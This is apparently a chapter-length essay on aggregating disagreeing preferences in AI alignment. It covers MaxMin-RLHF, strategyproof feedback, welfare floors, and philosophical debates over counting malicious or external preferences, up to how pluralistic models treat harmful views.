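Maximising the total can sacrifice anyone whose loss is smaller than other people's combined gains. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary:

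| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries tie for the highest average, at about 1.33, while medium summaries average 1. The Borda count, which standard training follows, ranks medium first. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", because nobody strongly favours medium summaries. But a model that always writes long summaries gives two of the three types of people nothing. Medium summaries give everyone 1, so someone who puts the worst-off first would choose them.

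### Maximising the welfare of the worst-off

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) build that priority into training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that when a population contains groups with different preferences, a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of the best model for a distinctive group. Their lower bound on the shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more unusual or its share of the data gets smaller.

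Their method first fits several reward models with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating which group the feedback came from and updating each group's reward model. It then looks for the model π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_u is the reward of group u and the last term penalises drift from the starting model π_ref. In a test with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. A model trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored concision. Chakraborty and colleagues report better results from their own method with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small models by current standards.

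Max-min can leave almost everyone worse off, because it doesn't count how many people lose. The assistant would flip a coin between the formats even if 9,000 colleagues preferred A. Someone who gets little from every answer can become the only person whose preferences matter. The method also works with groups, so a person whose needs differ from the rest of their group can still do badly.

Max-min's answer also depends on where zero welfare is set, a problem that Shirali and colleagues' proof exposes. The table gives a definite answer only because it measures everyone's welfare from a coin flip. If zero is instead the welfare each person gets from their less preferred format, the tenth colleague gets 20 units whenever the assistant uses B. A small chance of B is then enough to match what the others get from A, so the same rule uses A about 95% of the time. Choosing the zero point is a moral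 decision about what counts as being badly off, and a developer can easily make it by accident when scaling the reward models.

### Random dictatorship and strategic misreporting

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and does what that person wants. Drawing again for each prompt has the same average effect as drawing once. The rule needs only each person's favourite answer, and it gives every group influence in proportion to its size, so even a permanent minority sometimes gets its way. It can be bad at compromise because it never chooses an answer that everyone ranks a close second. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so the tenth colleague still cannot read nine out of ten summaries.

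The rule's main advantage is that it is strategyproof: nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Maximising the total, by contrast, is very easy to manipulate if people report the strength of their own preferences. Suppose one of the nine colleagues claims to prefer A by 13 units. The reported total for A rises to 21, against 20 for B, and the assistant switches from always using B to always using A. That colleague gains one unit, while the true total falls from +5.5 to −5.5.

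Max-min can reward the opposite lie, understating a preference. If each person's less preferred format scores zero, the tenth colleague benefits from reporting a preference of 5 units instead of 20. This lowers the use of A from about 95% to 83%, because she appears to need more B to be as well off as the others.

With two options, majority voting gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, since voting for the option you like less never helps. With three or more, rules based on rankings can reward misreporting. In the colour example from the previous section, red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6 although three of the five people prefer blue. If two of those three dishonestly rank red last, red's score falls to 5 and blue wins.

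*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that labellers can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method for maximising total welfare. It also shows that, under the second method, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case destroy almost all the achievable welfare. In the paper's example, the labeller disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that affects no one's welfare.

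Preventing manipulation can itself lower welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, the welfare from any strategyproof method (one immune to misreporting) can be as low as 1/k of the best achievable. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between a fixed pair of answers, and a rule that uses chance can only randomise among rules of these two kinds. The fixed person may want what everyone else hates, and the fixed pair may leave out every good answer.

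They propose a way round this under extra assumptions about the data and the behaviour a model can produce. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, with an adjustment for uncertainty. Someone already above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. The method is approximately strategyproof, and its losses shrink as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. In the example of the ten colleagues, though, the median preference is for A, so the median rule overrides the tenth colleague's preference just as majority choice does. The guarantee of shrinking losses therefore cannot cover a population that stays this lopsided as it grows. The median is hard to manipulate because it doesn't depend on how extreme the preferences on either side of it are, so it also ignores a strong preference that reflects a real emergency.

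### Welfare floors in impact space

A welfare floor is a compromise between maximising total welfare and protecting the worst-off. The developer sets a minimum level of welfare for everyone, then maximises the total within that limit. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the result and puts floors and most of the other rules into one framework.

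They assume that a fixed list of features describes every answer and that a person's welfare from an answer is a weighted sum of those features. For a choice z between two answers, let α_z record how the first differs from the second on each feature, and let θ_n record the weight that person n gives to each feature. If the model picks the first answer with probability p_z, its impact vector is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

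where the average covers the choices the model will face in use. Each entry of ψ shows how much more of a feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Person n's welfare is

$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

which multiplies each entry by the person's weight for that feature and adds up the results. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare ψ to quantities of goods and θ_n to the value a person puts on each one.

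The assistant's choice has only one feature, whether the summary is in format A. If the assistant uses A with probability p, the impact is ψ = p − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to +0.5. Nine colleagues each have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of −20, so total welfare is −11ψ. If nobody's welfare may fall below −0.25, ψ must be at least −0.25 for the nine and at most 0.0125 for the tenth. Total welfare is then highest at ψ = −0.25, where the assistant uses A a quarter of the time.

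The calculation works the same way with many features. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and each person's floor cuts off part of it along a plane, because U_n is linear in ψ. Finding the best remaining point is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently for many people. Working directly with the model's parameters would be much harder, because welfare is not linear in them.

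A floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the floor is equivalent to counting each of the nine colleagues as about 2.2 people, which is just enough to balance the tenth colleague's 20 units. A floor of 0 is always possible, because a coin flip gives everyone 0, but a higher floor may not be, since two people who want opposite answers to the only question cannot both do better than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues also suggest limiting each person's loss to a fraction of the most they could have gained, or guaranteeing everyone at least what random dictatorship would give them.

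A floor applies to a person's average welfare across all of a model's choices. A model can therefore meet the floor even if it gives someone a very bad answer to a medical question, as long as it also gives them many pleasing answers about cooking. A developer who wanted to prevent this would need separate floors for serious topics.

### Why pooled feedback resembles a random labeller

The framework also clarifies what standard training does with disagreement. When developers fit one model to everybody's comparisons, training settles at a point where the errors cancel out across the features:

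$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[(\mu_z - p_z)\,\alpha_z\right] = 0$$

Here μ_z is the share of labels that favour the first answer. Replacing p_z with μ_z in the formula for the impact vector therefore leaves ψ unchanged. The trained model has the same average impact as a procedure that draws a labeller for each prompt and copies that person's choice. The proof requires the training prompts to match those the model receives in use. It also concerns average welfare, so the model and the procedure can still give different answers to a particular prompt.

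If labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and each provides the same share of the labels on every prompt, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship.

This seems to conflict with the finding that RLHF exaggerates majorities, but Wojtowicz and colleagues have the model choose with the probabilities it learned from the comparisons, so it uses A 90% of the time in the example. The later optimisation step can sharpen those probabilities, as in the earlier streets example, and the model then behaves more like majority choice than random dictatorship.

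Hesitant labelling changes the result again. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who prefers A by 1 unit picks it only about 73% of the time, while the tenth colleague almost always picks B. A model trained on the pooled labels would then use A about 66% of the time. The nine colleagues' hesitation therefore conveys some information about how weak their preference is, but they have a reason to hide it. If one of the nine always picks A, its use rises to about 68%. That person gains roughly 0.03 units and the tenth colleague loses about 0.54. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when labellers are hesitant, exaggerating one's preferences in this way always benefits the labeller who does it.

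### What floors cost in real preference data

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the rules on Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries made more than 200,000 judgements of chatbot answers. They kept the 2,387 annotators who had given at least 20 responses, described the answers with 15 features and estimated separately how much weight each annotator gave to each feature. They then calculated each annotator's welfare under each rule.

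The welfare-maximising, RLHF and random-dictatorship rules harmed some people, meaning that they did worse than they would have with a coin flip between the answers. Welfare floors removed all harm below the chosen level, but this was guaranteed because the calculation used the same estimated preferences to apply the floors and to measure harm. It is more informative that average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from meeting the floors of a few people, which forced the model away from what suited the rest.

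Random dictatorship lost 26.0% of the highest achievable total on this dataset. In three other sets of human choices, it lost 15.7% for kidney allocation, 31.0% for the distribution of donated food and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider these losses limited, since the theoretical worst case has no bound, but a quarter of the possible benefit is a lot to give up for honest reporting. In return, when choices were highly predictable, welfare varied less between people than under RLHF or welfare maximisation.

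Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees hold only approximately if the features leave out something people care about or if training changes the model's internal representation. They also assume that a developer knows roughly what prompts a model will face. They do not claim that 15 features are enough in practice, and they leave open who should set the weights and floors.

The researchers tested the assumption that welfare is a simple weighted sum by adding squared features. On Community Alignment, the two versions' estimates of each person's welfare had a correlation of 0.79, and using the simpler version reduced total welfare by 4.0%. Estimates of how much each person's participation helps or harms each of the others were much less stable. When the researchers split every annotator's data in half, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The fitted preferences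 also predicted only about three-quarters of the choices left out of the fitting. A floor therefore protects a statistical estimate of what a person wants, which may differ from what they actually want.

### When a floor protects someone who wants others to lose

The definition of a floor doesn't depend on why someone has a preference. Suppose the nine colleagues still prefer format A by 1 unit, but format B is now a summary that mocks them. The tenth colleague can read charts easily and prefers B by 5 units only because he enjoys seeing the others humiliated.

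Without a floor, always using A gives the highest total, because the nine gain 4.5 units together and the tenth loses 2.5. A floor of −0.25 for everyone limits the use of A to 55%, because using it more often would reduce the tenth colleague's enjoyment too much and put him below the floor. The assistant then mocks the nine in 45% of its summaries, and total welfare falls from +2 to +0.2. Majority choice is the rule that protects the nine here, although it was the worst rule for the colleague with the screen reader. If the tenth colleague's enjoyment were worth 20 units, maximising the total would mean mocking the nine every time.

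Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another constraint that works in the opposite direction. It limits how far everyone else's welfare may fall below a reference level, and it gives relatively less weight to the people whose wishes would cause the fall. This would leave the assistant free to use A every time. But the constraint depends only on how much welfare the others lose. If that loss were the same, it would limit a colleague whose screen reader forced nine people to accept a slightly worse format just as much as one who enjoyed humiliating them. A developer can tell these two people apart only by considering why they prefer B, and none of these rules uses that information.

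## Whether preferences to harm or control others should count

Suppose 100 spectators watch a person suffer in an arena. Each spectator gains 1 unit of welfare from the sight, and the victim loses 50. The cruelty is a net gain of 50 if every preference counts, but a net loss of 50 if enjoyment of someone else's pain is excluded. With 1,000 spectators, the first total rises to +950 while the second stays at −50.

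The colleague who likes seeing nine others mocked in meeting summaries raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Philosophers and economists have mostly proposed either filtering preferences before adding them up or giving people rights that no total can override.

### Leaving malice out of the sum

The economist John Harsanyi believed that morality rests on people's preferences, yet he would have given the spectators' pleasure no weight. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), assumes that each person's preferences are consistent and that anyone making a moral judgement is equally consistent. He adds the principle of Pareto optimality: if at least one person prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. From these axioms he derives a formula for the welfare of society, W:

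$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i U_i, \qquad a_i > 0$$

Here U_i is person i's utility, which measures how well an outcome satisfies their preferences, and a_i is a positive weight. A fourth axiom, equal treatment, makes all the weights the same.

Harsanyi also gives a test for choosing between two societies, in which a person imagines having an equal chance of ending up in any position in either one and asks which they would prefer to live in. The arena has 101 positions, 100 worth +1 and one worth −50, so the average is about +0.5. Someone who counted every preference in this test would choose the arena.

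Two restrictions stop Harsanyi's theory from reaching that result. He counts only "true" preferences, the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He also excludes antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they are true preferences. He argues that our moral obligations to other people come from general goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else out of spite. A sadist is still a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count.

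This exclusion conflicts with Harsanyi's own axioms. A man who lives alone might enjoy watching an old film of real cruelty, whose victims died long ago without relatives. He prefers to watch it, and nobody has the opposite preference. The Pareto axiom then implies that it is morally better for him to watch the film, but the exclusion gives his enjoyment no weight. Harsanyi could apply the axioms only to the preferences that remain after the exclusion, but his proof would then depend on a moral judgement about which preferences are decent, whereas he had recommended the axioms because their philosophical assumptions were "almost trivial".

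The list also has a practical problem, because resentment is often a response to a real wrong, as when a tenant resents a landlord who has cheated him. A theory that ignores this resentment may miss the injustice. Harsanyi saw that he needed a general account of which interests are legitimate. He credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with the idea, regretted that Nelson gave no clear criterion, and left the matter for another occasion.

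### Leaving out every preference about other people

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences, which concern the goods, advantages or liberties a person gets for himself, and excluding external preferences, which concern what other people get. This criterion doesn't require anybody to judge whether a preference is wicked.

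Dworkin starts from the premise, which he presumes everyone accepts, that a government must treat its citizens with equal concern and respect. Adding up preferences seems to do this, since each person counts for one. But if the total includes external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, then what someone receives depends partly on how much others like her or approve of her way of life. Dworkin therefore thinks that counting external preferences corrupts the total. He also thinks that nobody can reliably separate them from personal preferences in a real vote, so he proposes giving people rights to the particular liberties that external preferences are likely to defeat, such as free speech and sexual freedom.

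The filter removes the pleasure of the spectators and of the mocking colleague. It also removes some preferences that look personal. A white man's wish to have only white people for company is about his own life, but Dworkin treats it as external because it depends on prejudice against black people. Dworkin does count a white applicant's wish to keep black applicants out of law school if the applicant's only motive is to improve his own chances of admission.

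*Is There a Right to Pornography?* (Dworkin, 1981) proposes a right to "moral independence", under which nobody should lose goods, opportunities or liberties just because officials or fellow citizens think his opinions about how to live are ignoble or wrong. A government that respects this right cannot ban pornography on the ground that it is demeaning or that most people find it disgusting. It could ban pornography if private use led to violent crime or kept large numbers of people away from work. Evidence that Shakespeare or the Bible had these effects would equally be a reason to ban them, so a ban on this basis implies no contempt for anybody's character.

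The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the best-known reply in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979; included in Nino's anthology *Rights*, 1992). Dworkin had called counting external preferences a form of double counting, as when non-swimmers support a swimming pool for other people's sake. Suppose 40 swimmers want a pool, 50 residents want a theatre, and 20 people who will use neither support the pool out of kindness. The pool wins by 60 to 50, but would lose by 50 to 40 if only personal preferences counted. Hart points out that no one in such a vote is counted twice. Each non-swimmer has one vote, and ignoring it would leave 20 people with none.

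Hart also argues that Dworkin has misidentified what is wrong with hostile preferences. He suggests that when England legalised homosexual acts between men in 1967, the votes of sympathetic heterosexuals may well have tipped the balance against those of disapproving ones. Both groups had external preferences. If only the disapproving preferences are objectionable, it is because they sought to deny other people a liberty, not because they concerned others. Losing a fair vote also doesn't mark the losers as inferior, since they may simply be too few and can try to persuade more people.

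If, as Dworkin argued, a right exists because external preferences threaten a liberty, the right should disappear as a society becomes more tolerant. His argument also doesn't apply to a tyrant who never claimed to be adding up preferences. Dworkin accepted these limits to some extent, describing the argument as only one possible ground for rights. Hart argued that people who cannot worship or love as they choose suffer chiefly from the loss of that freedom. If the wrong were unequal treatment, a tyrant could correct it by banning every religion.

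Dworkin's later version of the argument is harder to answer. He imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If the government counts that wish, Sarah gets more than an equal share, even though the whole reason for adding up preferences was to count everyone equally. A Nazi's wish that Jews should count for less undermines the calculation in the same way. The argument is convincing for preferences about how much people should count. The kind non-swimmers have no such preference, so it gives no obvious reason to ignore what they want.

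### Whether the filter removes kindness too

Dworkin's original filter removes altruistic preferences along with cruel ones, because both are external preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get. Michael Winger, a lawyer, objected in a letter to *The New York Review of Books* that the case for a welfare programme or any charity must rest on external preferences. He was right that the filter can change the result, but he overlooked the benefit to the recipients.

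Suppose a shelter would give ten homeless people 4 units each and take half a unit from each of ninety taxpayers. Sixty of the taxpayers want the ten to have somewhere to sleep, and satisfying that wish is worth 1 unit to each of them.

| Preferences counted | Homeless people | Cost to taxpayers | Taxpayers' concern for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +40 | −45 | +60 | +55 |
| Personal only | +40 | −45 | 0 | −5 |

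Under Dworkin's filter, which excludes external preferences, the town doesn't build the shelter. Harsanyi's exclusion would let the town build it, because it covers sadism, envy, resentment and malice but not concern for the homeless. Dworkin's filter would also exclude the votes of conscientious utilitarians, since someone who supports whatever policy she believes is best for everybody has an external preference.

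Counting kind preferences about other people can still be unfair. Suppose two patients need the only available dose of a drug. One would gain 10 units from it and has no friends. The other would gain 6 and has ten friends, each of whom would gain 1 unit from her recovery. Counting everyone's preferences gives the drug to the second patient by 16 to 10, which penalises the first for having no friends. If a hospital counted only the grief that friends would feel, and not their wishes, popular patients would still have an advantage.

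The hospital and shelter examples call for different treatment because they involve different decisions. A hospital shouldn't choose between patients with equal claims by how much other people care about them, but taxpayers deciding how generous to be with their own money can reasonably act on concern for others. A defender of Dworkin can also justify the shelter by arguing that homeless people have a right to it, whatever the taxpayers feel, but then the case for it doesn't depend on adding up personal preferences.

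### Filtering preferences or filtering decisions

In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin distinguishes output filters from input filters. An output filter blocks certain decisions however the preferences add up, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes some preferences before they are added up. Goodin defends input filters, and the case of the mocking colleague shows why rights alone may not be enough. If he enjoys the mockery enough, maximising total welfare favours it, and constitutional rights rarely cover mocking meeting summaries. An input filter that excludes his pleasure leaves only the nine preferences for the ordinary format, so the assistant uses that format.

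Goodin tries to justify the filter by the same values that make preferences matter. One of his premises is that we satisfy people's preferences out of respect for them, which gives no reason to satisfy a preference that expresses contempt for somebody else. Another is that people have preferences about their own preferences. An envious man, for example, may be ashamed of his envy and prefer that no one act on it. People also tend to leave motives they couldn't defend to others out of public debate, and so launder their preferences themselves. Ignoring such motives can therefore respect a person's own standards.

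This works well for people who regret their malice but badly for people who are proud of it. A committed racist may endorse his hatred after long reflection and announce it in public. Neither shame nor publicity will remove it, so Goodin has to fall back on the premise about respect, which the racist rejects. That premise may be morally sound, but the filter no longer judges the racist by his own standards. Publicity can also lead people to disguise spite. A resident who dislikes his new neighbours can talk about parking and property values instead, and his preference then passes through the filter.

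### The case for counting everything

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held that even the pleasure of ill will is good when considered by itself. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites as an opponent of excluding malicious preferences, defends a similar view in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). He imagines a universe whose only conscious being wrongly believes that others are in torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart thinks this universe is better than one in which the same being grieves over the imagined torment, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to hurt. On this view, cruelty is bad because of what it does to victims, and our disgust at sadistic pleasure comes from knowing that real sadists do harm.

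A utilitarian who counts every preference, including cruel ones, can still condemn the arena. The first calculation compared the cruel show with no show at all, but the organisers could put on a different one. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian philosopher, made this point about the Roman games: the crowd could have had chariot races or football. If football gives each of the 100 spectators 0.8 units, it produces 80 units with no victim, which is more than the arena's 50.

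Fear adds to the loss. If any of the 101 people might be the next victim, and each loses half a unit to worry, the total loss is 50.5 units, which cancels the arena's net gain. Harsanyi defends stable rights on similar grounds, arguing that moral rules shape people's expectations and plans, so breaking a rule whenever it seems useful does wider damage. Better information would also weaken some hatreds, since many depend on false beliefs about the people hated. Finally, many people in England before 1967 would have called gay men's wishes too perverse to matter, and counting every preference gives no official the power to make that judgement.

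These are good reasons to expect that malicious preferences will usually be outweighed, but they don't guarantee it. The arena's net gain per spectator is 1 − 50/n, where n is the size of the crowd. With 100 spectators, football is the better option if it gives each of them more than half a unit. With 1,000, it has to give each more than 0.95, so it must be almost as enjoyable as the cruelty. The organisers could also calm everyone else's fears by choosing victims only from a small group that others never expect to join. And, as Gabriel observed, a well-informed person can still be malicious.

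Dworkin objects more generally that arguments from long-term benefits give "contingent reasons for convictions that we do not hold contingently". He was writing about free speech, but the point applies at least as well to the arena. Most people who condemn it wouldn't change their minds if they learned that the crowd was larger or the football duller than they had supposed. A consistent utilitarian can answer that moral confidence isn't evidence, and that people hold firm convictions about cruelty because it so rarely does good. That explains the conviction, but on the utilitarian view the victim's safety still depends on the size of the crowd.

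### Two readers and one book

Preferences to control others cause problems even when nobody adds up welfare. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen imagined two people and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that was the subject of an obscenity trial. One person is a prude and the other is keen to read it. Either the prude reads the book, the enthusiast does, or nobody does.

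| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Enthusiast reads it |
| Enthusiast | Prude reads it | Enthusiast reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than expose the enthusiast to it. The enthusiast would like to read it, but is even more pleased by the idea of the prude having to. Sen then compares the options in pairs:

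1. "Nobody reads it" and "prude reads it" differ only in what the prude reads. If he is free to decide that for himself, "nobody reads it" is better.
2. "Enthusiast reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what the enthusiast reads. If he is free to decide, "enthusiast reads it" is better.
3. Both people prefer "prude reads it" to "enthusiast reads it". By the Pareto principle, "prude reads it" is better.

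The rankings form a cycle. The enthusiast reading beats nobody reading, which beats the prude reading, which beats the enthusiast reading. Whichever option society chooses, it either overrides one person's freedom to decide what he reads or goes against a preference both people share.

Sen proved more generally that no rule can work for all possible preferences, respect unanimous ones (the Pareto principle), let at least two people each decide one private matter, and always avoid such cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result does not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each of these people has the final say over only one pair of options, yet even this small freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which many economists had regarded as almost beyond dispute.

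**Trading rights away.** One reply is that a right to decide includes a right to bargain with it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard developed a version of this reply in *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974). If the prude refuses to read the book, the enthusiast will use his own right and read it, which is the prude's worst result. The prude therefore does better to give up his right and read the book himself, on condition that the enthusiast doesn't. Both prefer this to the enthusiast reading it, and neither was forced into it.

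The bargain would be hard to keep to, because once the prude has the book, he gets his favourite result by leaving it shut. The enthusiast would have to check that he was reading, and Sen objected that enforcing such a contract would itself intrude on private life. Trading does, however, help explain why some suffering that people watch for pleasure can be acceptable. If each of the 100 spectators gave the victim 0.6 units, the victim would end up 10 units better off and each spectator would still gain 0.4. This is roughly what happens when a crowd pays to watch a boxer. Unlike the victim in the arena, the boxer can refuse, though this protects him less if he is so poor that any offer is hard to turn down.

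Discounting meddlesome preferences removes the cycle. The shared preference for the prude to read the book depends on each man's interest in what the other reads. If we count only what each man wants to read himself, the prude wants not to read and doesn't mind whether the enthusiast does, while the enthusiast wants to read. Both get what they want if the enthusiast takes the book.

Julian Blau's *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975) identifies meddling without measuring how strongly people feel. The two options that differ only in whether the prude reads the book are next to each other in his ranking, while the two that differ only in whether the enthusiast reads it are at opposite ends. The prude therefore cares more about the other man's choice than about his own, as does the enthusiast. Sen later suggested a gentler approach, in which people with liberal values may not want their own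 meddling preferences to count. If the prude withdraws his, there is no longer a unanimous preference to satisfy, and the enthusiast can read the book.

Discounting preferences to control others can produce a result that everyone involved would give up for another. In Sen's example, both men prefer that the prude read the book rather than the other man. Whoever applies the filter has to tell them that their agreement doesn't matter because they agree for the wrong reasons. That seems acceptable for preferences this intrusive, and Sen took the example to show that the Pareto principle is less innocuous than it looks.

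**Rights as limits on choice.** The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. In Nozick's view, a right lets a person settle part of the world by choosing, and society then decides among the options that remain. Once the prude decides not to read and the enthusiast decides to read, only one of the three options remains, so society has nothing to rank. As Hart explains, Nozick's theory treats rights as "side constraints" on what people may do to each other, rather than goals to maximise. In the arena example, the victim's right rules out the cruelty before anyone counts the crowd's preferences.

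This avoids the cycle, but the two readers still end up with a result that both like less than another. Sen replied that a theory of rights can't ignore such effects altogether. Nozick's approach also needs a separate account of which rights people have. T. M. Scanlon's *Rights, Goals and Fairness* (1978) suggests one that considers consequences without adding up preferences case by case. On his account, a claim that people have a right generally depends on three others: that without the right, individuals or institutions would behave in a certain way, that the result would be unacceptable, and that the right would produce a different result. Much of the purpose of rights is to give people a fair share of control over important parts of their lives. A right to choose one's own books fits this account well, since other people will often want to interfere. Scanlon doesn't treat rights as absolute.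 If a village limits each household to one bucket of water a day during a drought, nobody should keep to the limit while the pump-house is on fire.

### Malice, indifference, disapproval and competition

Harmful preferences differ in how the harm relates to what the person wants, so the same filter can treat them very differently.

| Kind of preference | Example | Role of the harm | Harsanyi's exclusion | Dworkin's filter |
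|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | A spectator enjoys the victim's pain | It is the aim | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Indifference | A resident dumps waste beside a neighbour's house to save money | It is a side effect | Counts it | Counts it |
| Moral disapproval | The prude wants nobody to read the novel | He may not see it as harm | Depends on the motive | Ignores it |
| Competitive want | An applicant wants the only vacant job | It follows from scarcity | Counts it | Counts it |

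A **malicious** preference is satisfied only if someone is really harmed, so malicious spectators will feel cheated if they learn that the victim they watched was an actor who felt no pain. *Antisocial Preferences*, an article published by Edge, describes laboratory games in which people can destroy other players' money, sometimes at a cost to themselves. Paying to make someone else poorer, with nothing to gain, is fairly good evidence of spite. The article distinguishes this from paying to punish someone who has broken a social norm. A filter that ignored every wish for another person to lose would also ignore a robbery victim's wish to see the robber punished.

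Indifference can do as much damage as malice. Suppose 100 residents each save 1 unit by dumping waste beside one neighbour's house, and the neighbour loses 50. The total is +50, as it was in the arena, but nobody wants the neighbour to suffer, and the residents would be just as happy if he moved away. A filter for malice would not change this total, and neither would Dworkin's, because each resident only wants cheaper rubbish disposal. Hart warns that personal preferences can threaten liberty as well, since people may want to suppress speech that endangers their prosperity or security. A right, compensation or a welfare floor would protect the neighbour.

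**Moral disapproval** can easily look like malice to the people it targets. Hart notes that a majority may consider a minority's way of life sinful and still regard its members as equals, or even restrict them out of concern for their souls. Such a restriction can be just as damaging as a malicious one, but the motive is different. It is also a mistake to treat a moral judgement as a taste. According to *Human Welfare* in the London Review of Books, Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams describe utilitarianism as putting all interests, ideals and desires on the same level and representing them as preferences. But someone who says that the arena is wrong is giving a reason to close it, which would be just as good if nobody else gave it, rather than reporting a small personal discomfort to be added to the total.

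Objections can be considered for their reasons without counting how many people share them. Suppose 10,000 people each lose 0.01 units from knowing that someone is reading a scandalous novel in private, and the reader gains 20. Counting their disapproval gives a total loss of 100, which outweighs the reader's gain and justifies a ban. If their disapproval isn't counted, they can still argue that the book does harm and produce evidence. Dworkin's filter allows people to argue that a policy is unjust, but it doesn't allow the number of people who believe this to decide the matter. His right to moral independence also rules out the argument that a way of life is ignoble, even if that is true. Many religious citizens would find this restriction hard to accept.

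**Competitive wants** involve someone else's loss only because there isn't enough to go round. An applicant for the only vacant job must hope that her rivals don't get it, but unless she is envious, she would be content if the employer created a second job. Dworkin discussed a real example in *The New York Review of Books*, after a law school rejected DeFunis, a white applicant. The school considered minority applicants separately, and most of those it accepted had predicted grades below the level at which it screened out other applicants. It conceded that it would certainly have accepted a minority applicant with DeFunis's grades. DeFunis's wish for a place was personal, as were the wishes of those who got one. A filter that excluded such wishes as hostile would have left the school with no preferences to consider.

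People's motives are often mixed. Dworkin considers people who object to pornographic advertisements in the street. Some may simply dislike the sight, as they might dislike neon signs in a country village. He suspects that for many the dislike is mixed with disapproval of their neighbours, or with annoyance at their own interest in the pictures, and he doubts that anyone could separate these motives. Ratings and votes make separating them harder, because they record only the choice.

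## How pluralistic models handle harmful views

About 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, according to 2014 UNICEF figures cited by Kazeev and Phan. Physical punishment at home is still legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, although the World Health Organization associates it with developmental and mental-health harms. Most people who hold this belief presumably want their children to turn out well, so a filter for malicious preferences would not catch the belief. The three forms of pluralism treat this belief differently.

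Suppose 1,000 parents, whose views match those of adults worldwide, ask a chatbot whether they need to smack their children. A distributionally pluralistic model matched to the same population would say yes to about 300 of them. Its answer doesn't depend on who is asking, so about 210 of those 300 would be parents who didn't already believe smacking was necessary. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could reduce such harm by limiting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. If that ruled out "yes", the model would say no to every parent, but it would no longer match the population. This would help the parents but mislead a researcher who was using the model to pilot a survey on child discipline.

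A steerably pluralistic model recommends smacking children if someone has told it to reflect a belief in physical punishment. A developer can ban that attribute, but a model can also be steered to reflect a group of people. Suppose a user asks for the view of parents in a country where 60% favour physical punishment. If the model gives only the majority's view, it repeats the harmful advice and misrepresents the other 40%. If it omits that view, it no longer represents the group faithfully. Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving a range of answers when a group disagrees internally, which turns the problem into one about Overton pluralism.

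An Overton-pluralistic model lists a harmful view if it counts as reasonable. Popularity alone can qualify an answer, so a belief held by 30% of adults would pass most thresholds unless the developer added a safety restriction. In Sorensen and colleagues' scheme, an answer can even count as "correct" if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds agree with it. Requiring agreement across backgrounds gives some protection to people whom a view harms, since they are likely to reject it, but it gives less to young children, who are rarely polled.

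Sorensen and colleagues also suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. The model could then tell the parent, without recommending physical punishment, that three in ten adults consider it necessary and that health authorities consider it harmful.

### Describing, voicing, endorsing and acting

The harm a view does depends partly on how the model uses it. Disapproval of same-sex relationships gives four cases:

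| What the model does | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the view | It reports that most people in a country disapprove of same-sex relationships | It may overstate how common or well founded the view is |
| Voices the view in role | It writes dialogue for a hostile father in a novel | Someone may use the words outside the story |
| Endorses the view | It tells a gay teenager that his feelings are an illness | The teenager may believe it |
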